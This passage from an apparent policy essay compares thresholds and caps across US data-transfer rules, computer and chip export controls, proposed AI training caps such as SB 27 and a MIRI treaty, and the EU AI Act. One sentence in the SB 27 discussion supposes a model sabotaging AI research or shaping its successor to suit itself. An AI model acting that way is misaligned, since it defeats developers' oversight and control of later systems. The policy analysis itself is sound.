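If a dataset combines several kinds of data, the lowest of their limits applies. The count covers everything that one American person or company makes available to the same foreign party within 12 months. Data still count if they are encrypted or the names are removed.

The American rule restricts transfers of data, not the size of a database. An American hospital can hold the health records of a million patients without coming under the rule. If it wants a Chinese company to store the records of more than 10,000 of them, it must meet federal security requirements. A data broker may not sell the records of more than 10,000 patients to a Chinese buyer unless an exemption applies. The same number is therefore a threshold for the storage contract and a cap for the sale.

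The Department of Justice's final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), explains why its limits depend on the size of a dataset. More records give a foreign government more people to blackmail or recruit, and a sample of a population can reveal much about the rest. The thresholds also exempt small transactions, which would otherwise create paperwork for little benefit. The Department set lower thresholds for more sensitive data, but said that the evidence supported distinctions only between orders of magnitude, such as 1,000 and 10,000.

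Several commenters objected to particular limits. One pointed out that a bank making two transfers a month, each covering 450 people, would exceed the limit for financial data within a year (the total is 10,800). The Department replied that it had to consider all the transfers together. If 50 American companies each gave the same Chinese firm the genomes of 99 people, the firm would have 4,950 genomes, and the rule would not have covered any of the transactions. That was an argument against raising the limits, but it also shows a weakness in them, because a buyer can already assemble a large collection by buying a little from each of many sellers.

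The Department's rule covers any quantity of location data from listed military sites, and any quantity of data that a seller markets as being about government staff. A single record of either kind may be dangerous, so a minimum quantity would not be useful.

It is still unclear whether the rule works. The Department began enforcing it on 8 July 2025, and the Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers* (2025) described it as largely untested after its first six months.

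### What carries over to AI

The premise that governments don't regulate databases is wrong. Sweden regulated them for 25 years before replacing its 1973 act with a broader one in 1998. A defender of Chollet could reply that these laws protect personal data regardless of the database software used. That is a fair point about the 1998 act, but a weaker one about the 1973 act, which applied only when a computer was involved.

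His prediction about ageing is more accurate, at least for permits. A law that requires official approval for every instance of a technology becomes unworkable once the technology is everywhere, and Sweden reached that point within a few years. But the Data Act had no minimum size, so even small registers needed permits. A permit for training runs above 10^26 FLOP would begin with far fewer applicants. It would run into Sweden's problem only if runs of that size became common and nobody raised the threshold.

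Palme's bulletin board is the closest parallel to a general-purpose model. The Data Inspection Board wanted to know what each register was for, and Palme couldn't say. A developer couldn't give a useful answer about a language model either, so a licence tied to a list of approved purposes would probably fail for the same reason. A duty to test the model for specific dangers, or to protect its parameters from theft, doesn't depend on such a list.

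Neither Sweden nor America capped the size of databases, so their experience offers little evidence about caps on model size. The American rule does show that legislators can use size without capping it, by applying a size threshold when data are transferred to someone else. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a rule on releasing a model's parameters or sending them abroad.

Size is also a better proxy for danger in the American rule than in a compute threshold. The rule counts people, and each additional person in a leaked medical file is another possible victim, whereas compute is only loosely linked to harm. A limit of 10,000 patients should last longer than a limit in megabytes or in FLOP, which becomes less meaningful as training methods improve. It could still become outdated. One commenter warned that AI might lead to discoveries that changed how much risk the government could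 accept, and the Department said it would monitor the technology and could change the numbers through further rulemaking.

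## Computers and transistors: speed and size limits in US export law

American export officials have set numerical limits and required a licence for products above them, whereas Swedish officials judged each register of personal data individually. The limit for computers was a speed, which the government raised almost a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002. Since January 2025, one of the limits for chips has been the number of transistors, Chollet's example of a size measure that nobody would use for regulation.

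### The licence threshold for fast computers

Fast computers are used to forecast the weather, but also to design weapons and simulate nuclear explosions. The US government therefore required exporters to get a licence before selling machines above a set speed to certain countries. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This is a rate, like FLOP/s, whereas the thresholds in AI law are for total operations.

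GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes how the system worked from January 1996. The government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan. For the second, they needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. The limits for the third tier's 50 countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, were 2,000 MTOPS for military customers and 7,000 for civilian ones. The government essentially prohibited exports of fast computers to the fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. The system was therefore a threshold for China and close to a cap for Iran. It did not limit the computers that Americans could build or buy at home.

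The table shows the main steps. From 1996 onwards the figures are those for the third tier.

| Date | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1993, before the first increase | 195 |
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military customers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| By the end of 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions to the threshold since 1993, most of them in the last two years of that period. The threshold doubled about every ten months on average.

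Regulators used MTOPS for only a few more years. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) reported that the Wassenaar Arrangement had recently switched to teraflops, or trillions of FLOP/s. The Arrangement is a forum where several dozen countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States dropped MTOPS later in 2006 but continued to control computers by speed, measured in the new unit.

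### Desktops and clusters

Ordinary computers soon exceeded the early limits, which were meant for supercomputers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell any of them to the Chinese army, or to sell the faster ones to a Chinese bank.

The government could deal with faster desktops by raising the speed threshold, but this did not address clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share a calculation over a network. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this the following February. When the government raised the threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, clusters of uncontrolled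 machines had already reached two and a half times that speed. The laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". A computer centre in India, which was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes, advertised its own cluster design.

GAO concluded that the system was "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines, and a buyer could combine many of them. Raising the threshold to 70,000 MTOPS would not have solved the problem. Government experts and computer companies agreed that MTOPS was an outdated measure that did not account for new processor designs or clustering. The advisory committee examined three alternatives, but none solved the clustering problem. A limit on individual AI chips has the same weakness, and a limit on training runs could have it too if developers learn to spread one run across many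 sites.

### The security cost that nobody analysed

The evidence is mixed on whether the controls had ever been useful. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable in capability to a single fast computer. The State Department disagreed and thought clustering had made effective control impossible.

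GAO was closer to the Defense Department on this point. It warned that raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. If that is right, the old threshold was still restricting those countries, even though clusters could in theory match it.

Nobody knows how much, because the government did not do the analysis. A 1998 law required the President to justify each increase to Congress by addressing whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers might have, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found the justifications inadequate in both of its reports. The justification for the January 2002 increase named ten companies whose machines would supposedly make 190,000 MTOPS widely available early that year. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys,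 was making such a machine, and that some of the others had no plans to.

The forecast came from the industry that had asked for the increase. Its representatives told defence officials that these machines would sell in large numbers, and that foreign competitors would win the Chinese sales if the threshold wasn't raised. The Commerce Department did no formal study of its own on foreign supply, though it insisted that its review had been thorough. This looks like mild regulatory capture, or at least like officials trusting a prediction from people who stood to gain from it.

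The President's report also argued that fast computers would be of little value to countries without experience in using them. GAO pointed out that this ignored China and Russia, which had the experience. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, this matters because a country with data from real nuclear tests can use a fast computer to replace some of its tests and hide its progress. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires such data, which few countries have. They add that a fast computer isn't essential for a basic bomb, since engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules.

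This history supports Chollet's remark that caps age badly, since the MTOPS limits certainly did. It is still unclear whether they were also pointless, as he claimed, and the last increase in the limits came before most of the machines that were supposed to make it necessary. The controls also kept support in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the licensing and inspection requirements.

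### Chips designed to fit the limits of 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it was over two limits, one on its calculation speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 was over both. About a month later Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which put it under the second limit. Nvidia later made the H800, a similar version of its more powerful H100.

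These sales were legal, and the buyers lost fairly little. BIS later said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It rewrote them a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which removed the test of connection speed. The main remaining test multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the A100 this gives

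312 × 16 = 4,992

which is just over the limit of 4,800. The A800 has the same score, so it now needed a licence too. BIS also added a test of performance relative to a chip's area, which made it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

The MTOPS limits took years to become outdated, but Nvidia got around the 2022 limits almost immediately, without any advance in technology. It could reduce its chips' connection speed and still provide most of what its customers wanted. A compute threshold is harder to avoid with so little sacrifice, because a smaller training run usually produces a less capable model.

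A limit's effect also depends on the licensing policy for products above it, which can make the limit almost a cap or little more than a paperwork requirement. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review.

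### Thirty billion transistors

Limits on performance also depend on somebody being able to check it. Making a chip usually involves several companies. One company designs the chip, and a chip factory called a foundry, such as one of TSMC's, prints it on a disc of silicon. A packaging company then mounts one or more of the pieces cut from the disc, called dies, in a finished product, sometimes with high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips use to handle large amounts of data.

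BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a foundry may not know what it is making. The designer can lie about the chip's performance. The contract may stop the foundry from examining the design file, and performance can be hard to judge even with the file. A packaging company can also combine modest dies into a powerful product after the dies leave the foundry.

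In 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits as well, and it worried that customers would order chips just below 50 billion. The rule of January 2025 therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry with an order to export now has to work through these steps:

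1. It checks the manufacturing process. The rule covers logic chips, which do calculations, if they come from the "16/14 nanometer" generation of processes or a later one. That generation is about ten years old, so the rule covers a great many ordinary chips.
2. It presumes that any such chip is an AI chip for data centres and is subject to the licence requirements for those chips.
3. It checks who designed the chip. The presumption no longer applies if the designer is on a list of approved companies, which began with 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony. The rule also gave temporary "authorized" status to other designers based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, provided the foundry reported on them to BIS.
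4. If the designer has neither status, the foundry can rely on the number of transistors in the finished package. The total must be below 30 billion, and someone trustworthy must attest to it. This can be the foundry itself, if it does the packaging outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, or one of 24 approved packaging companies.
5. If the package contains no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule leaves 2028 unclear.

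A chip that fails all these tests needs a licence wherever the rules require one for an AI chip. An approved designer's chip is still subject to the performance limits, but BIS trusts the designer to report the chip's performance honestly.

Nobody actually counts the transistors. The rule estimates them for each die with a multiplication and adds up the dies in the package:

transistors ≈ transistors per square millimetre × area in square millimetres

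If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 20 billion transistors and passes. Two such dies in one package count as 40 billion and fail, as does a single die of the same size made on a process twice as dense. In practice, the rule limits the area of silicon, and the permitted area shrinks as manufacturing improves.

BIS chose this measure because companies could verify it. A foundry knows which process it is using, and it can get the transistor count from the packaging company without trusting the customer. BIS also thought a product below the limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. The count is a proxy for performance, which is a proxy for usefulness in training AI. It is much better at ruling out chips than at identifying dangerous ones. For example, Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop processor, has 134 billion transistors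 and avoids the presumption only because Apple is an approved designer.

So the United States does regulate chips by transistor count, but not in the way Chollet had in mind. The rule uses a threshold of 30 billion transistors to decide which exporters must meet a burden of proof, and only when they can't rely on the designer's identity. It doesn't forbid anyone to make a chip with more transistors than that.

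### The industry's objections

In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents almost the whole American chip industry by revenue, asked for several changes, most of them about the work of proving that a chip was below the limit. It wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors because they were unlikely to be useful for training AI. Such chips would pass the test anyway, but without the exemption companies would still have to arrange suitable packaging and an attestation.

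The association made a similar case for prototypes. Several designers often share one silicon wafer to test their designs, and each may receive only a few hundred dies, too few for serious AI work. It also wanted an exemption for chips that a foundry makes to test its own processes.

Another objection concerned timing. If the designer lacks approval, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it can ship the dies. But the packaging company can't examine the finished product until the dies arrive, so it can attest only to a plan.

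The association also asked what counts as a transistor. Designers routinely include nonfunctional "dummy" transistors to help etching and polishing proceed evenly across the chip. The association wanted BIS to exclude them, but an estimate based on area and density makes no obvious allowance for them. Limits that look simple in a statute often need a long list of definitions. The European Commission, for example, has to decide which calculations count toward a model's training compute.

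These complaints are reasonable, but they are mostly reasons to improve the rule, and BIS could have accepted nearly all of them while keeping the limit of 30 billion transistors.

### The change of November 2026

The rule still stands, but since 19 November 2026 the companies that worried BIS most can no longer use the transistor count. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduces the ways to overcome the presumption. It also requires licences for chips going to data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whether the change applies to a designer depends on where it is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

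이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the US has closed both routes that rely on a transistor count to designers with a base or parent company in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia, dividing an AI chip into parts with fewer transistors than the limit, and having foundries in Taiwan or South Korea make them. These designers now need approved or authorized status, or the exporter needs a licence. An unapproved designer in Germany can still use the transistor count.

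The rule had immediate effects. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. TSMC would generally limit Chinese designers to the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's much more advanced 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. If so, the earlier checks left a substantial gap, though it isn't clear under what arrangements TSMC made those chips.

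The new approach also affects more products that are harmless. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that the approach threatens the supply of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Under the old rule, a Chinese company's television chip could qualify by having few enough transistors, but now the number of transistors makes no difference.

The transistor limit lasted 22 months for Chinese designers. BIS withdrew it six weeks before its first scheduled increase because the agency no longer believed that counting transistors could distinguish harmless orders from disguised ones, not because technology had made the limit outdated.

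### Scheduled increases and limits tied to a purpose

The MTOPS limits had no schedule for increases, so each one needed a new decision and gave the industry another chance to lobby. Setting increases in advance avoids this and lets companies plan, but officials have to forecast the technology years ahead. In December 2001 the government could not correctly predict which computers would be on sale within a few months. Sastry and colleagues' proposal to review AI thresholds every year requires less foresight, but each review gives companies a new chance to lobby.

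The transistor schedule is also cautious. It raises the limit by a third in four years, while the MTOPS threshold doubled about every ten months. The increase applies only to products without high-bandwidth memory, so the limit stays at 30 billion transistors indefinitely for products with it, which are the most likely to be AI chips.

A fixed limit makes sense if the purpose is to deny somebody a particular ability. A computer that can simulate a warhead is just as useful for that purpose after desktops reach the same speed, though it is harder to control. A limit meant to pick out the most powerful machines of the day has to rise with the industry, or it will soon cover ordinary computers too. Legislators who set a compute threshold for AI need to decide which of these purposes it serves. If they raise it on a schedule to spare ordinary developers, they may also exempt models that are just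 as dangerous as the ones that first worried them.

Tying a limit to a purpose can also reduce the burden. Under the limits set in January 1996, a civilian buyer in China could get, without a licence, a computer more than three times as fast as a military buyer could. But a seller can't easily tell how a general-purpose computer will be used after delivery, and GAO found that the United States had been unable to monitor the use of many computers it had exported to China. A buyer's nationality is easier to check than its intentions, although front companies can disguise both.

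All these limits also applied only to exports. When the MTOPS threshold fell behind the technology, American exporters had to apply for more licences and may have lost sales, but their customers at home could still buy any computer. If Congress had instead banned Americans in 1996 from owning a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS and never changed the limit, most new desktops would have been illegal by 2004.

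## Proposals for real caps on AI training and research

A cap on AI training would restrict developers at home, unlike the export limits on computers and chips. People were calling for such a cap months before Chollet wrote. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter that Ng and LeCun discussed. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

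The letter included no way to measure a model's power. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders could not have checked whether a new model exceeded it on either. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Supporters of a pause have since proposed numerical limits, the strictest of which is a thousandth of the loosest.

### Four drafts with a ceiling on training

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It sorts training runs into three bands:

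- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must submit their code, their data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, unless officials make an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.

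A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Governments can't recall models that people have downloaded, but they could still try to stop anyone from improving them much.

The treaty also limits speed, which makes the limit on totals easier to enforce. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed a run reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but 10^24 takes much longer:

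10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would set the ban at 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he revised in 2025. In his example, the American government would begin by asking companies to stop larger runs for reasons of national security. The request would go to any company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, design what they call a "pause button", and mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare these three drafts with a fourth, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues:

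| Draft | Training ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Speed ban above (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

Aguirre's draft also restricts inference compute, capping the rate for running a model at 10^20 FLOP/s. About 100,000 H100s at top speed would reach that limit.

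A cap of 10^24 would have allowed OpenAI to train GPT-3 under inspection, but it would have ruled out Trinity Large, both Llama 3 models and even the small Qwen3-8B. A cap of 10^27 would have allowed all five, and only the larger Llama would have needed a licence.

### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

The drafts agree on the kind of rule but disagree on whether AI development has already gone too far. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that a cap set too high could be disastrous. They therefore set theirs slightly below the training compute of strong open models from August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They need this margin for better methods because they want the halt to last for decades if necessary.

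A cap of 10^27 FLOP allows development to continue for a while. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) puts the training compute of that year's frontier models at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so developers could still have used at least ten times more. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a threshold above the frontier lets through models with new abilities that are hard to predict, and a threshold at the frontier may let through models that are already dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious choice, but may burden developers unnecessarily.

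The number of people a cap affects also depends on its level. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which a small company can afford, while a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million.

The numbers are not quite comparable because the drafts count compute differently. *Keep the Future Human* counts the larger model's training compute toward a distilled model's total, while the European Commission's guidelines do not. A small model could therefore exceed Aguirre's limit even if its own training took little compute.

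Each cap would need revising as methods improve. Under the treaty, the head of a technical body could change the cap immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Inspectors' access to medium-sized runs would help by showing how much models trained with a given amount of compute had improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues would regularly convene an expert panel and give it the results of broad capability tests. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute, the panel could lower the cap. They don't want such tests to trigger the pause, because tests can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of.

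These revisions would have to lower the cap to keep an ability out of reach, whereas the American limits on computer exports were raised over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability shrinks between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the slowest rate, after a little over six years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what now takes 10^27. At the fastest rate, this would happen in less than two years.

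Scher and colleagues cite precedents from arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of them, and a 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Both treaties resemble a training cap much more than a limit on databases would, and they show that governments sometimes agree to numerical caps below what they already have. But the comparison, like the one with uranium, weakens as training methods improve.

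### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development and ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason (November 2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*).

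A ban on traits doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper, but like a capability threshold, it is hard to apply before a model exists. The bill has not become law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reports that Sanders was still urging Congress in December to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

### Caps on research instead of on a training run

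A developer can obey a cap on training runs and still use its remaining chips for experiments that make the next run more effective. AI systems now do part of this research, and many people in the industry worry about a loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress.

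A week later, on 5 August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published tentative designs in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a temporary pause on all model improvement, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A milder version might require 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so it would gain little by hiding commercial research there, and auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

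Another of their designs would let a company use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since the model finished training. The company could still sell access to the model immediately. The delay would lengthen each cycle in which one model helps build the next, and it would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. Eventually, the group would prefer to limit risk directly, for example to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. They admit that such judgements are subjective and would be vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

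State Senator Josh Becker put two of these ideas into a California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which he introduced on 7 December 2026. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session does not begin in earnest until 4 January 2027. Becker argued that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it." Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, is a sponsor of the bill.

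In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain how the bill would work. It covers a developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year. From 1 April 2027 such a developer would face two limits:

1. It could use no more than a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
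2. For a certain period after the last change to a model's parameters, it could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but not use it to develop better AI.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the period blank. It also requires monthly reports on models and compute use. From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that these powers could extend to absolute limits on capability. He also mentions SB 11, a bill from the same day that would impose an outright moratorium.

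In SB 27, 10^25 FLOP is a threshold that helps determine who is covered, while the percentage is a cap. The percentage should age better than a fixed number of FLOP because it scales with a developer's computing power. If the legislature chose 20%, a developer with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, and 400,000 if it bought another million. Improved hardware would therefore not make the cap absurdly strict, but the cap would not stop research from growing either.

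The threshold is more likely to become outdated. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they note that the delay applies only to models above 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with a new model just below the threshold, which may already be better than the older, larger models the delay would allow. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. They also criticise the counting method, because each developer could choose how to measure its operations and which chips to assign to research, and so report a smaller research share.

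Congress may also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan discussion draft, not yet introduced, that would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Enforcement abroad

A cap in one country may simply let another take the lead. Scher and colleagues accept this, estimating that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries alone might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their treaty therefore needs global enforcement, starting with export controls and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a project that ignores them. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful about the United States acting alone. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and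 fewer advances to steal. This seems right, but Chinese companies could still make advances of their own.

Enforcing even a global treaty would require finding hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a site with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. The 10,000 figure comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis alone. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment would make the search harder.

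A strict cap is much harder to enforce than a loose one. At full speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 32 years to reach 10^27. Scher and colleagues chose the lower cap for safety, so inspectors would have to find far smaller sites.

Supporters reply that inspectors could use sales records, informants and whistleblowers as well as satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. New chips are easier to trace than old ones because few factories make them. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

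### Ageing and the cost to harmless research

People on both sides of the debate share Chollet's prediction that caps won't age well. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that new methods would soon make any fixed number outdated, and Barnett warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Developers could also weaken a cap by spreading a training run across many small clusters.

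Lowering the cap deals with this only until the limit reaches ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor. So they would also restrict research into better training methods. A cap on compute would not be enough to stop such research, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Limiting developers to 8 H100s would have blocked only about half of the innovations in the paper's catalogue, and so would limiting them to the total compute used to train GPT-2.

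Supporters therefore answer Chollet by proposing to slow the ageing itself through restrictions on research. This would seriously hinder harmless work, because the same improvement in training can help a medical model and a dangerous one. An official list of permitted techniques also shares a weakness with Sweden's permits for registers, since it cannot include methods that have not been invented yet. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, as it should not cover things like spellcheckers. But they argue that people could go on using existing models, that hobbyists would rarely reach 10^22 FLOP, and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

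The treaty's proponents accept its remaining drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller has little reason to accept foreign inspectors and a list of approved methods, however well designed the treaty is.

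SB 27 would require much less. Its main limits apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, so a university or small company could train what it liked. This threshold also makes it hard to see the bill as regulatory capture, and Mowshowitz argues that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Another gap is that a start-up, being exempt, could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any delay, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the large developer. Independent checks on how developers divide their compute would not become compulsory until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect.

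## The EU AI Act: a law on uses that gained a compute threshold

The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law on uses, much like the one Chollet would recommend two years later. The first draft contained no compute figure. In December 2023, after a dispute over whether the law should cover models at all, negotiators added a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the Act does not cap training.

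### The design of 2021

The Commission sorted AI systems by what people do with them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, describes four levels of risk:

- Some practices are illegal, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. The proposal listed four of these, and the Act passed with eight.
- High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Examples are software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan.
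- Chatbots and deepfakes carry a duty of disclosure, so that people know they are dealing with AI.
- Everything else is free of duties. While preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that this would be 85% of AI systems.

The Act can place the same software at different risk levels depending on how it is used. An employer may not use a camera system that reads emotions from the faces of staff, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use one on its customers if it posts a clear notice, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. However, the Act also counts this as a high-risk use.

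Some of the harms the Commission had in mind take very little compute to cause. Van der Geest's *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025) describes a fairly simple program that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. The program used data such as dual nationality and income, and it wrongly flagged many poor and minority families. The agency pursued them for debts they didn't owe, and some families were separated. Van der Geest also links the program to suicides. A rule on deciding who gets public benefits would have covered this program, which used too little compute to meet any plausible threshold.

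### Why ChatGPT did not fit

The draft relied on a system's intended purpose, the use its provider had in mind. A company that sells software for sorting job applications knows what its product is for. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without any such purpose, and people could use it to sort applications, mark exams or write poems.

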